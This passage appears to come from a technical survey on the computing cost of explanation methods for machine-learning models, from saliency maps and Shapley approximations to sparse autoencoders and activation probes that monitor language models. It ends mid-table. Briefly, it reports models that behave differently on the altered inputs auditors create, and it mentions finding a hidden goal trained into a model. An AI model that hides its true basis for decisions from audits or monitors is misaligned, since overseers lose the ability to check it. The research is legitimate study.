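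The method then needs the gradient ∇L(z) for each training example. Each gradient takes as much computation as three forward passes, so a training set of 750,000 X-rays requires the equivalent of 2.25 million forward passes. An organisation could compute the gradients once and save them, but they would take up 150 terabytes. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* (2025) notes that the computation required increases with both the size of the model and the amount of training data. This helps to explain why the car insurer in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews could not answer customers in time.

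### What a 10-millisecond model would take

At 10 milliseconds per forward-equivalent, without batching, the methods take the following times. The settings are illustrative.

| Method | Settings | Forward-equivalents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Last convolutional layer | Just over 1 | Just over 10 ms |
| Input gradient | One forward and one backward pass | 2 | 20 ms |
| LRP | One run | About 3 | 30 ms |
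| Integrated Gradients | 50 steps | 100 | 1 s |
| SmoothGrad | 50 noisy copies | 100 | 1 s |
| Occlusion | 169 patches | 170 | 1.7 s |
| LIME | 1,000 samples | 1,000 | 10 s |
| Kernel SHAP | 2,000 sets, one blank reference | 2,000 | 20 s |
| Random masking | 4,000 masks | 4,000 | 40 s |
| Counterfactual search | 500 steps at five values of λ | 5,000 | 50 s |
| Kernel SHAP | 2,000 sets, 100 reference images | 200,000 | 33 minutes |
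| Influence functions | Gradients for 750,000 training images | 2.25 million | 6 hours |
| Exact Shapley values | 30 regions | 1.07 billion | 124 days |

The figure for influence functions excludes the computation needed to solve the linear equations. Computing exact Shapley values over 31 regions would take 248 days, because each extra region doubles the computation.

Whether 10 seconds is too long depends on how many predictions need an explanation. A radiologist who opens a few doubtful scans a day might accept LIME's delay. A payment company that scores a million transactions a day with the same model needs less than three hours of processor time a day for the predictions. Explaining every prediction with LIME would take 116 days of processor time each day, so the company would need at least 116 processors instead of one.

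### What batching changes

Graphics processors can run many inputs through a network at once. A small batch often takes only slightly longer than a single input, because one input leaves much of the chip idle. The 50 points in Integrated Gradients do not depend on each other, so a program can batch them. If the batch takes five times as long as one point, the explanation takes 0.1 seconds instead of 1 second. The processor still does the work of 100 forward passes, and it must hold 50 sets of activations in memory at once.

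Once the processor is fully occupied, each additional step of Integrated Gradients adds to the running time. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that the method took about 1.6 milliseconds per step even with batching, and that the total time rose in proportion to the number of steps.

Some methods cannot use batching in this way. Guided Integrated Gradients, a variant that determines its path as it goes, must finish each step before starting the next. A gradient-based counterfactual search has the same limitation, though several searches can run in parallel. Researchers also sometimes choose not to batch. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, processed one input at a time to avoid losing numerical precision.

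Even with very effective batching, exact Shapley values soon take too long to compute as the number of regions grows. A processor that could run 1,000 images in the time of one would finish 30 regions in three hours, but 40 regions would take 127 days. Batching may also shorten the wait without much reducing the bill for an organisation that pays by the amount of computation.

### The explanation overhead ratio

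A common way to express the cost of an explanation is to divide the time it takes by the time the prediction takes:

explanation overhead ratio = T(explain) / T(predict)

In the unbatched example, the ratio is 2 for an input gradient and 1,000 for LIME. Tolay (2026) measured this ratio in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* for decision-tree models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices, and explained their predictions with TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for computing Shapley values on trees. The times therefore do not apply to neural networks, but they show how the ratio can be misleading.

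| Model | Time to explain 1 record | Ratio | Time to explain 5,000 records | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.3 ms | 25 | 5.6 s | 13,026 |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 3.3 ms | 12 | 1.5 s | 358 |
| Random forest | 126 ms | 9 | 701 s | 28,217 |

For a single record, the random forest had the lowest ratio of explanation time to prediction time, even though its explanation was by far the slowest. It took about 100 times as long to explain as the decision tree, but its predictions were also slow, which kept the ratio down. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show which model is fastest to explain.

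The ratio of explanation time to prediction time also changes with the batch size. For the random forest, it rose from 9 for one record to more than 28,000 for 5,000 records, because predicting in a batch took much less time per record. The forest scored one record in 14 milliseconds and 5,000 in 25 milliseconds, while the time per explanation rose only from 126 to 140 milliseconds. Each 5,000-record explanation time is a single measurement on an ordinary Windows computer, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact ratios.

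Tolay reports absolute times as well as ratios. The absolute time determines whether a security analyst can wait for the explanation. The ratio is more useful for estimating how much computing capacity an organisation would need beyond what it already uses for predictions, provided the batch size matches its workload.

The computation needed also depends on the model's structure. According to Sarpong and Commey, the computation TreeSHAP needs grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. XGBoost had 300 trees and the forest had 150, but the forest's trees could be 20 levels deep instead of 8. At 5,000 records, explaining the forest took 476 times as long as explaining XGBoost, although the two models had very similar accuracy.

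### Measured times on neural networks

Some explanation methods can be slow even on a small neural network. In *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026) timed several methods on a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, using a bank-loan dataset with 21 attributes. SHAP took 1,717 seconds, LIME took 106 seconds, Integrated Gradients (20 steps) took 0.11 seconds, and the input gradient and LRP took about 0.01 seconds each.

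These times are totals for all the explained records. The description of the experiment gives 1,000 records, although the text beside the timings refers to them as the validation dataset. If 1,000 is right, SHAP took 1.7 seconds per record and LIME took 0.1 seconds. A forward pass of such a network takes only a few hundred multiplications, so most of that time probably went into creating altered records, calling the model and fitting regressions. For tiny models, counting forward-equivalents can seriously underestimate the running time.

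The additional computing time did little to improve the explanations. Oliva and Lago-Fernández score an explanation by removing the features it ranks as unimportant, then removing those it ranks as important, and comparing how well the model performs in each case. The ideal score is close to 1. On the loan data, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both scored 0.55, and the input gradient multiplied by the input scored 0.54. LIME scored 0.57 when its results were multiplied by the input values and −0.21 when they were not. The researchers devised this metric themselves, and the methods might rank differently on another one.

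They then dropped SHAP from their tests on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, because it took too long. On ImageNet photographs they dropped LIME as well. They had treated each colour channel of each pixel as a separate feature, which gives more than 150,000 features per photograph. LIME can handle photographs if the user first divides them into a few dozen regions, so its omission reflects the difficulty of pixel-level explanations more than a general limit of LIME. Of the remaining methods, Integrated Gradients scored 0.86 on the photographs and the input gradient 0.65, so the 20 steps were worth the extra computation there.

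A fixed runtime budget limited which explanations Mozolewski and colleagues could compute for neural networks that classify time series, such as heart recordings. Of their 43 datasets, LIME provided explanations for 28, SHAP for 27, and Anchor, which searches for a short if-then rule that accounts for the prediction, for 25. Long series with many measurements caused the failures. Comparisons of explanation methods may therefore include the slower ones mainly where inputs are small, which leaves less evidence about how well those methods would work on the large inputs for which organisations often use deep learning.

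### Why language models cost more to explain

A forward pass of a typical transformer takes roughly two operations per weight for each token. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 7 × 10¹³ operations to read a 512-token medical report, 7,000 times as many as ResNet needs for an image. LIME with 1,000 samples still needs as much computation as 1,000 forward passes, so one explanation takes two hours at 10¹³ operations per second. Hardware 100 times as fast would take 72 seconds.

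Longer inputs need more computation because each pass takes longer and there are more features to score. Hiding every token in turn takes one pass per token, so doubling a document's length doubles the number of passes and at least doubles the computation in each, for a total increase of at least fourfold. The increase can approach eightfold for very long documents, because transformers compare tokens with one another and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. *Progressive Localisation in Localist LLMs* suggests that SHAP could need thousands of forward passes for a 512-token report, though it gives no measurement.

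People can reduce the number of features by scoring whole sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) did this with prompts that averaged about 15 sentences. Fifteen sentences still have 32,768 combinations, so LIME reached its cap of 1,000 calls for each prompt. If each call costs one cent, explaining a one-cent answer costs ten dollars.

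A language model's answer consists of many predictions, one for each token. An engineer can explain the whole answer with a single backward pass by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, but explaining 200 tokens separately takes 200 backward passes. With methods that alter the prompt, the engineer can either measure how likely the original answer is under each altered prompt, which takes about one forward pass per prompt, or have the model write a new answer each time. With 1,000 altered prompts and 200-token answers, the second option requires the model to write 200,000 tokens, and the engineer also has to decide how to measure the difference between two answers.

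Customers of a remote service must pay for all of these calls, even when the company running the model could get an input gradient with about as much computation as two forward passes.

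## Making explanations cheaper, and what is lost

Engineers can produce explanations faster by doing less computation for each one, or by training a second model to predict what a slow method would produce. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient XAI Techniques*, call the first approach non-amortised and the second amortised. An amortised explainer takes a lot of computation to train, but can then explain any input in a single pass.

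Chuang and colleagues compared SHEAR, a non-amortised method, and CoRTX, an amortised explainer, with ordinary SHAP on census records with 13 features. SHAP took 0.99 seconds per record. SHEAR took 0.014 seconds with about the same error, and CoRTX took 0.00015 seconds with about three times the error.

### Doing less work for each explanation

Halving the error of a random-sampling method usually takes four times as many samples, so choosing the samples well is often a better use of computing time than drawing more. Permutation sampling, for example, estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen orders of the features. An improved version also runs each order in reverse, so that a feature that came early the first time comes late the second, and the errors tend to cancel. The two-region scan in the previous section has only two possible orders, so averaging one order and its reverse gives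 the exact values of 0.45 and 0.35.

Kernel SHAP can use the same trick by pairing each set of visible features with the set of features it hides. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) measured how many model evaluations each variant needed to reach a fixed accuracy on three tabular datasets. Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 without pairing and 250 to 1,000 with it. For permutation sampling, reversing the orders reduced the range from 300–1,000 to 200–500. This saving barely reduces accuracy, but a few hundred evaluations per explanation is still too many for a large model.

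SHEAR reduces computation further by considering only the features that interact most with the one it is scoring. Other methods score groups of features, like the whole sentences in the previous section. If a bank sorts the 30 columns of a loan application into six groups, such as income and credit history, it can compute exact Shapley values for the groups from 64 model outputs instead of 1.07 billion. The bank will not learn which column within a group mattered. For text, a program can consider each word only in combination with its neighbours. With two neighbours on each side, a 500-word document needs at most 16,000 model runs, but the method will miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of a phrase several words away.

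These shortcuts all assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, but language models often don't. *llmSHAP* shows that this variation can break some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive, and that faster variants agree less closely with the exact values.

### Why the fast method for trees does not work on deep networks

Exact Shapley values are quick to compute for models with certain structures. In a linear model, if hiding a feature means setting it to zero, the feature's Shapley value is its weight times its value. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) notes that the amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of features.

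TreeSHAP does something similar for decision trees. Suppose one leaf of a credit model applies to people who earn more than £30,000 and have never missed a payment. Only those two features determine whether an applicant reaches the leaf, even if the application form has 30. TreeSHAP therefore works through the features on the path to each leaf, counting how many feature sets of each size would lead there. It then adds up the results for all the leaves and trees, because the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values.

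According to Chuang and colleagues, the direct calculation takes on the order of T × L × 2ᵈ steps, for T trees with L leaves each and d features. TreeSHAP replaces 2ᵈ with the square of the depth, without losing accuracy. For 300 trees of depth 8, with 256 leaves each and 30 features, this reduces the number of steps from about 8 × 10¹³ to 5 million.

A deep network has no short paths of this kind. After a few layers, most activations depend on a large part of the image, and the output is not a sum of terms that each depend on only a few pixels. A network that replaces negative values with zero behaves like a linear model within small regions of its input space, but the number of these regions can grow exponentially with depth.

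Fast Shapley methods for networks therefore either approximate the values or require changes to the network. DeepSHAP, an approximation that works backwards through the layers, took about 0.3 seconds per image in Jethani and colleagues' tests, compared with 27 seconds for Kernel SHAP. It was worse than Grad-CAM at finding the regions whose removal hurt the classifier most. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* notes that methods designed for networks may need special modules or training procedures, which rules them out for a finished model. *Verified SHAP* (2026) instead computes bounds that provably contain a network's exact Shapley values.

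### Explaining fewer cases, or explaining them later

An organisation can also keep a slow method and use it less often. The payment company in the previous section needed at least 116 processors to explain a million transactions a day with LIME. If it explains only the 1,000 transactions it blocks each day, a single processor can finish in under three hours. The company would learn nothing about the fraud its model let through, so it might also explain a random sample of 1,000 other transactions, which would take just as long.

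Chuang and colleagues point out that users differ in how long they can wait. Self-driving cars and automated advertising auctions need explanations almost immediately, but medical diagnosis allows more time. A hospital could compute its explanations overnight and discuss them at a weekly review, but a radiologist who read a scan during the day would still have had to decide without one. The hospital would also have to keep every scan it might want to explain, along with the version of the model that scored it, since a newer version may produce the same score for different reasons.

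### Training a model to produce the explanations

FastSHAP, Jethani and colleagues' amortised explainer, normally involves training two extra networks. One is a surrogate for the original model. Most classifiers cannot handle missing pixels, so the surrogate learns to reproduce the original model's output from partly hidden images. The surrogate's output when only the regions in set S are visible serves as v(S).

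The other network is the explainer, which takes an input x and returns a score φᵢ for each feature. Training minimises the average of

[v(S) − v(∅) − Σ φᵢ(x)]²

where the sum covers the features in S, and v(∅) is the output with everything hidden. The average runs over many inputs, all the classes and random sets S, which the program draws with the same preferences as Kernel SHAP. In other words, the scores of the visible features should add up to the change in the output when those features appear.

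In the two-region example, showing only A raises the output by 0.2, showing only B raises it by 0.1, and showing both raises it by 0.8. Scores of 0.2 and 0.1 would match the single-region changes perfectly, but Shapley values have to add up to 0.8. Of the pairs that do, 0.45 and 0.35 have the smallest squared error, and they are the exact Shapley values. FastSHAP can therefore be trained without computing Shapley values in advance, although Chuang and colleagues describe it as learning from approximate ones.

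In practice the explainer's scores will not add up exactly. Jethani and colleagues correct this on tabular data by dividing the shortfall equally:

φᵢ ← φᵢ + [v(all) − v(∅) − Σ φⱼ] / d

If the explainer returned 0.40 and 0.32, the correction would add 0.04 to each. This step provably brings the scores closer to the true values. It was not applied to images, so image scores need not add up to the model's output.

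For an image, a single pass returns a 14 by 14 grid of scores for each of ten classes. On tabular data, Jethani and colleagues measured accuracy by how many model evaluations a sampling method needs to reach the same accuracy. That number was between 200 and 2,000, depending on the dataset and the method. True Shapley values for images required too much computation, so the researchers removed the highest-scoring regions from 1,000 images, or kept only those regions, and checked how often a classifier trained on partly hidden images still gave the original answer. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with accuracies averaged over different amounts of the image removed or kept.

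| Method | Accuracy with top regions removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with top regions kept (higher is better) | Minutes to explain 1,000 images | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 694 |
| Kernel SHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 460 | 362 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.64 | 0.78 | 454 | None |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.38 | None |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 538 |

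FastSHAP did best when the top regions were removed, but Kernel SHAP with the same surrogate did clearly better when they were kept. Amortised explanations are not always good. CXPlain, an older amortised explainer that does not use Shapley values, took nine hours to train and did worse than Grad-CAM on both measures.

### When the training pays for itself

If training takes T seconds, a sampled explanation takes s seconds and an amortised one takes a seconds, the explainer has saved computing time after

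n = T / (s − a)

explanations. With 100 GPU-hours of training (360,000 seconds), 10 seconds per sampled explanation and 0.01 seconds per amortised one, n is 360,000 / 9.99, or about 36,000.

Jethani and colleagues' timings imply much lower numbers. Including training, FastSHAP would take less total time than Kernel SHAP after about 1,500 images on CIFAR-10, and after about 130 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. But many organisations would otherwise use Grad-CAM, which is already fast. Compared with Grad-CAM, FastSHAP would need about two million images on CIFAR-10 and more than half a million on Imagenette to make up for its training time. The case for choosing an amortised explainer over a fast gradient method therefore depends on better explanations, because the saving in computation is tiny.

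When the model changes, the explainer may need retraining, and the count towards breaking even then starts again. In the 36,000-explanation example, a payment company that explains a million transactions a day would break even in less than an hour. A group of hospitals with 1,000 scans a day would need 36 days, so it would never break even if it updated its model and retrained the explainer every month. If clinicians opened only 50 explanations a day, breaking even would take almost two years. Chuang and colleagues consider long training times a barrier for systems that learn continuously from new data.

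If an organisation updated its model but kept the old explainer, the explainer would still produce tidy heatmaps, but they would describe the previous model. Comparing a few dozen of them with slow, sampled explanations of the updated model would reveal a large discrepancy and require little computation.

Amortised counterfactuals are quicker to check than feature attributions. Chuang and colleagues describe networks that learn to generate an altered input directly, which avoids a new search for every case. One forward pass of the original model on the altered input shows whether the outcome changes, though not whether a smaller alteration would have been enough.

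### Recent amortised explainers

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) extends amortised explanation to text classifiers based on BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. Sampling Shapley values took 3.47 seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor, more than 150 times as long as one forward pass. The paper's explainer learns from sampled scores and then predicts scores without running the classifier again. Sampling the training scores for 10,000 texts would still take nearly ten hours at that speed, and the explainer will learn any consistent errors in them.

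*GRAIL* (2026) trains a FastSHAP-style network to imitate a slow attribution method for time series such as heart recordings. The average speed-up was between 33 and 257 times, but these averages were distorted because the first explanation in each run took about 1.6 seconds longer than the rest. At first, the network returned the average score for every recording. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, so it could not represent scores that depend on when something happens in the recording. Adding the position as an extra input solved the problem. Measuring speed alone would not have revealed this failure, because a network that always returns the average is just as fast.

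*OperatorSHAP* (2026) addresses a different reason for retraining. It explains neural operators, which are networks that predict physical quantities such as temperature across an area and can work with coarse or fine grids. Training the explainer at several resolutions lets it handle different grids, so it may not need retraining when the grid changes, though it might still need it when the underlying model changes.

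### Saliency maps from the forward pass

Some devices lack the resources for even one backward pass. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019) presents SMOE Scale, a method intended for robots, phones and satellite imagery, where hardware may barely keep up with a video feed or lack the memory to store every activation. It calculates a saliency map from the activations that the network produces anyway.

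At each position in a layer, the network has r activations x₁ to xᵣ, one for each filter. With μ as their mean, the score for that position is

score = (1/r) × Σ μ × log₂(μ / xₖ)

A position scores highly if its activations are both large and uneven, which suggests that a few filters have detected something specific. If half the activations are 1 and half are 2, the score is 0.127. Doubling them all doubles the score to 0.255. Values of 2 and 3 are larger than 1 and 2 but closer in proportion, so they score only 0.074. If all the activations are equal, the score is zero.

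The program computes such a map at five layers, from a grid of 112 by 112 positions near the start of the network to 7 by 7 near the end. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the image and takes a weighted average. On ResNet-50, this increases the computation of a forward pass by 0.3% to 1.0% and uses about 117 kilobytes of extra memory.

To test the maps, Mundhenk and colleagues blanked out either the most or the least important pixels in the ImageNet photographs. They then retrained a network from scratch on the altered images, because blank patches would confuse a network that had never seen any. They scored each method by adding up the network's accuracies with the important pixels kept and subtracting its accuracies with them removed. SMOE Scale scored 1.30, compared with 0.04 for a simple gradient. A variant of SmoothGrad, which takes far more computation, scored 1.41. Grad-CAM++,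 a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 1.37 alone and 1.44 combined with SMOE Scale.

This is good evidence that the maps find informative parts of a photograph, but weaker evidence about how the original network used those parts, because the accuracies come from newly trained networks. The formula also doesn't account for what happens to an activation afterwards, so a strong activation gets a high score even if later layers don't use it.

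The formula also doesn't depend on the class. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map is the same whether the user asks about "cat" or "dog", and a network that checks X-rays for five findings would have a single map for all of them. Mundhenk and colleagues suggest multiplying the map by a class-specific one from Grad-CAM++, but this requires a short backward pass.

### Explanations from past predictions

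Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, propose an explainer that needs only a set of inputs and the predictions the model has already made for them. It fits a simple formula:

C(x) ≈ F(G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ))

C(x) is the model's prediction, and G is the best guess before anything is known about the case. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much the guess should change once the value of feature j is known, and F converts the total to a probability. The program hides features at random during fitting, so the formula has to work for any subset of features. fⱼ(xⱼ) serves as the importance of feature j.

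Rawal and colleagues tested Rule of Thumb on a fine-tuned language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. On a laptop without graphics acceleration, SHAP took an average of 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation, which includes fitting the formula, and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each one after that. The paper uses these later explanations to claim that its method is about 13 million times faster.

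That ratio excludes the time spent on fitting. With fitting included, Rule of Thumb needed about 19 minutes for all 101 test cases, while SHAP would need about 37 hours, roughly 115 times as long. In 15 smaller experiments with tabular data, Rule of Thumb was on average 432 times as fast as SHAP. In the court experiment, fitting the method and producing one explanation took less time than producing one explanation with SHAP. Rule of Thumb also avoids the extra calls to a remote service, which by default are 500 per explanation for SHAP and 5,000 for LIME.

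The evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Law students had marked the passages that justified each judgment, and Rawal and colleagues checked whether the explanations ranked those passages above the rest. Rule of Thumb scored 0.77 and SHAP 0.74, compared with 0.47 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. But the students were explaining the court's decision, not the model's. The researchers therefore dropped every case the model got wrong, although those are often the ones an engineer most wants to understand. Even when the model is right, it may have relied on something no lawyer would mark. The researchers acknowledge that a higher score means closer agreement with the students, not necessarily a better explanation.

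A method with access to the model's weights can be faithful without needing new predictions. The linear formula above is exact, and the average of CheXNet's heatmap equals the network's score before conversion to a probability, apart from a constant. Past predictions alone contain much less information. Suppose one loan model uses only income, another uses only postcode, and the applicants on record with high incomes are the same ones who live in expensive postcodes. Both models would have made the same predictions, so Rule of Thumb would give them the same explanation, which could not be right for both. Running each model on a high-income applicant from a cheap postcode would reveal the difference.

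An explanation can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs yes when exactly one of two conditions holds, and all four combinations are equally common. Neither condition alone predicts the output, so Rule of Thumb would give both zero importance, even though the model uses nothing else. Shapley values would divide the credit between them.

Rawal and colleagues make a related objection to training and explaining a mimic model, a common way of auditing systems that outsiders cannot query. They trained five mimics of Amazon's product rankings, with accuracies between 69% and 72%, and found that SHAP ranked the features differently depending on the mimic. Rule of Thumb avoids the choice between mimics, and its fitting procedure has a single best solution for suitable functions fⱼ, but that solution can still be wrong about how Amazon's system works.

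Rule of Thumb has an advantage when a model behaves differently on artificial inputs than on real ones. In one set of experiments, models based their decisions about real people on race or gender but switched to harmless features when given the altered records that SHAP and LIME create. In nine of the ten experiments, SHAP or LIME identified the sensitive feature as the most important at most 5% of the time, while Rule of Thumb did so more than 89% of the time in every experiment. New predictions on altered inputs therefore help only if those inputs are realistic enough for the model to handle them as it handles real ones.

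Rule of Thumb is best understood as a description of which features predict a model's behaviour. In an experiment with 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs, its formula matched GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, on 97.6% of the images held back for testing. Rule of Thumb can also include features that the model never received. In a test of CV screening, Rawal and colleagues added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the explanation, although the model had seen only a summary of the CV. They found almost no effect. A strong effect would have been useful to an auditor looking for discrimination, even though the model could not have used these features directly.

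An organisation that can make a few extra calls could combine the two approaches. It might take 20 cases, replace the five highest-ranked features one at a time with realistic alternative values, and see whether the prediction changes. That takes 100 calls, compared with 10,000 for SHAP at its default setting. If the predictions hardly change, the highest-ranked features are probably only correlated with the ones the model uses.

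## Reading the activations of language models: sparse autoencoders and probes

A language model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, so an organisation that runs its own model can examine them without running the model again. It can use a probe, which checks only for a property chosen in advance, or a sparse autoencoder, which can reveal features that nobody was looking for. Training a large set of sparse autoencoders can take as much computation as billions of forward passes, while fitting a probe may take the equivalent of a few thousand.

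### How a sparse autoencoder works

Suppose a model has a hidden size of 5,120, which means that each layer represents each token as a list of 5,120 activations. Since a single activation rarely stands for one concept, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the list x in two steps:

f = max(0, Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

The list f contains the strengths of the features, of which there may be tens of thousands, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. Each column of B is the direction in the activations that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts A, B, a and b to minimise the average of

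‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, so that the autoencoder uses only a few for each token. Some newer versions of this penalty count the active features instead of adding up their strengths.

With only two activations, x might be (4, 3). If the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the autoencoder can rebuild x from the first two with strengths of 4 and 3, or from (0.8, 0.6) alone with a strength of 5. Both give a reconstruction error of zero, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature, so training favours the single feature. Neither term of the formula measures whether a direction corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as legal language or a city in France.

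### What a sparse autoencoder costs

Once trained, a sparse autoencoder takes fairly little compute to run. With 16 features per activation, the dictionary has 81,920 features, and computing f takes about 840 million operations per token, a little over 1% of what it takes to run a model with 32 billion weights on that token.

Most of the expense of sparse autoencoders comes from training them. At two bytes per activation, one layer of a 32-billion-weight model produces about 10 kilobytes per token. Storing the activations for four billion tokens of training text takes 41 terabytes for one layer and 2.6 petabytes for all 64. Autoencoders for every layer would have about 54 billion weights in total, more than the model itself.

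In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features. The company says the project used more than 20% as much computation as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations (a pebibyte is roughly 1.1 petabytes). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10²². That is enough to run a model with nine billion weights once on each of about 3.5 billion documents of 1,000 tokens. The company reported that the successor, Gemma Scope 2, involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained weights.

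Other organisations can download these autoencoders for free, so a company that uses a Gemma model avoids most of the set-up cost. A company with its own model has to pay that cost itself, and a company that has fine-tuned a Gemma model has to at least check that the published features still fit.

The features also come without labels, so a person has to look at passages where each one is active and describe what they have in common. Assuming this takes one minute per feature, labelling 30 million features would take 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work. A language model can write the labels instead. Assuming it reads 2,000 tokens of examples per feature at one dollar per million tokens, this would cost about $60,000. Someone still needs to check the important labels, because a description that fits the passages where a feature is most active may be wrong for the rest. Researchers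 can reduce this work by labelling only the features that appear in the cases they are investigating.

### Why Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority in 2025. The team had hoped to make any activation readable. It measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild activations with a given number of features, and this accuracy improved. But nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features were useful.

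The team learned more when it tested sparse autoencoders on concrete tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing particular knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for. For example, they revealed that models have features for whether they know facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers discover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

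Later in 2025 the team adopted a broader approach, which it called pragmatic interpretability, in place of pursuing a near-complete account of how a network works. Researchers would choose a task with a measurable result and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. They would use more elaborate methods only if these failed.

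Critics saw this as giving up on understanding. One argued that the most important scientific discoveries come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out. A researcher who must show a measurable result within weeks will probably avoid questions whose uses are hard to predict. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team granted that undirected research might produce the biggest discoveries, and wanted part of the field to continue it.

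This is mainly a disagreement about how researchers should spend their time. An organisation that needs a working system this year has less reason to wait for a general theory. If it already knows what it wants to detect, the team's results suggest that a probe is the better choice. Otherwise it cannot train a probe, and a sparse autoencoder may be worth the expense.

### Why probes are so cheap to run

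In its simplest form, a probe has one weight for each activation and computes

score = b + (1/n) × Σⱼ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the list of activations for token j in one layer, n is the number of tokens, and w · xⱼ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The same formula as in CheXNet converts the score to a probability. With a hidden size of 5,120, the probe has only 5,121 parameters. An engineer runs the model once on each labelled example, saves the activations and fits the weights to the labels.

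In use, the probe needs almost no extra computation because the language model has already computed every xⱼ to produce its answer. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, estimate the number of operations as follows:

mean-pooled probe: L × H + 2H

separate text classifier: 2 × P × L

L is the number of tokens, H is the hidden size and P is the number of weights in the classifier, a second language model that reads the same text. "Mean-pooled" means that the program averages the activations over all tokens. Averaging before applying the probe's weights gives the same score as the formula above with fewer multiplications. Averaging takes L × H operations, and applying the weights takes 2H.

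For 1,000 tokens and a hidden size of 5,120, the probe takes 5,120,000 + 10,240 operations, or about 5.1 million. A classifier with eight billion weights takes 16 trillion operations, about three million times as many. The table compares these figures with those for other ways of reading the same text, for a monitored model with 32 billion weights. A rolling probe scores every token, averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens and returns the highest average.

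| Method | Extra operations for 1,000 tokens | Forward-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 5.1 million | 0.00000008 |
| Rolling probe | 10 million | 0.00000016 |
| Sparse autoencoder, one layer, 81,920 features | 840 billion | 0.013 |
| Text classifier with 8 billion weights | 16 trillion | 0.25 |
| Running the text through the 32-billion-weight model again | 64 trillion | 1 |

Almost all the attribution methods in the earlier sections take at least one forward-equivalent, and some take thousands. The counts for probes leave out extracting the activations from the software that runs the model, which may well take more work than the arithmetic.

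The last row of the table applies when the activations are not available, for example to a customer of a remote service. The customer could run the service's answers through another model and probe that model's activations, but this requires a full forward pass. With a 32-billion-weight model, the pass takes four times as much computation as the text classifier. Guan and colleagues tried this method with responses from two smaller models, and their probes generally became less accurate.

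### How accurate probes are

The same researchers compared probes with text classifiers on 829 responses from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open language model, of which 346 were harmful. They measured how often a randomly chosen harmful response scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one. The result was 0.982 for the mean-pooled probe and 0.996 for Qwen3Guard, a text classifier with four billion weights. (A score of 0.5 would be no better than chance.)

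This small difference can mean many more false alarms. The researchers set each method's threshold to flag about 5% of safe responses in a separate sample. On the test set, the mean-pooled probe caught 98.6% of harmful responses but also flagged 19% of safe ones (about 92 of 483). Qwen3Guard caught 96.8% of harmful responses and flagged 5.6% of safe ones (about 27). The sample used to set the thresholds contained only 51 safe responses, so part of the gap in false alarms may be due to chance.

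The rolling probe did better when the researchers checked responses while the model was still writing them. It caught 91.3% of the harmful responses and raised a false alarm on 1.7% of the safe ones. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and usually raised the alarm earlier, but it also flagged 5.8% of the safe responses. An organisation that needs to avoid interrupting legitimate users might therefore prefer the rolling probe even if both cost the same.

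### Probes in Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a larger test. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests can closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems. The researchers fitted the probes to activations from the middle of the model on 3,175 examples. They trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate set of prompts.

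They compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. They scored both by a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Weighted error |
|---|---|
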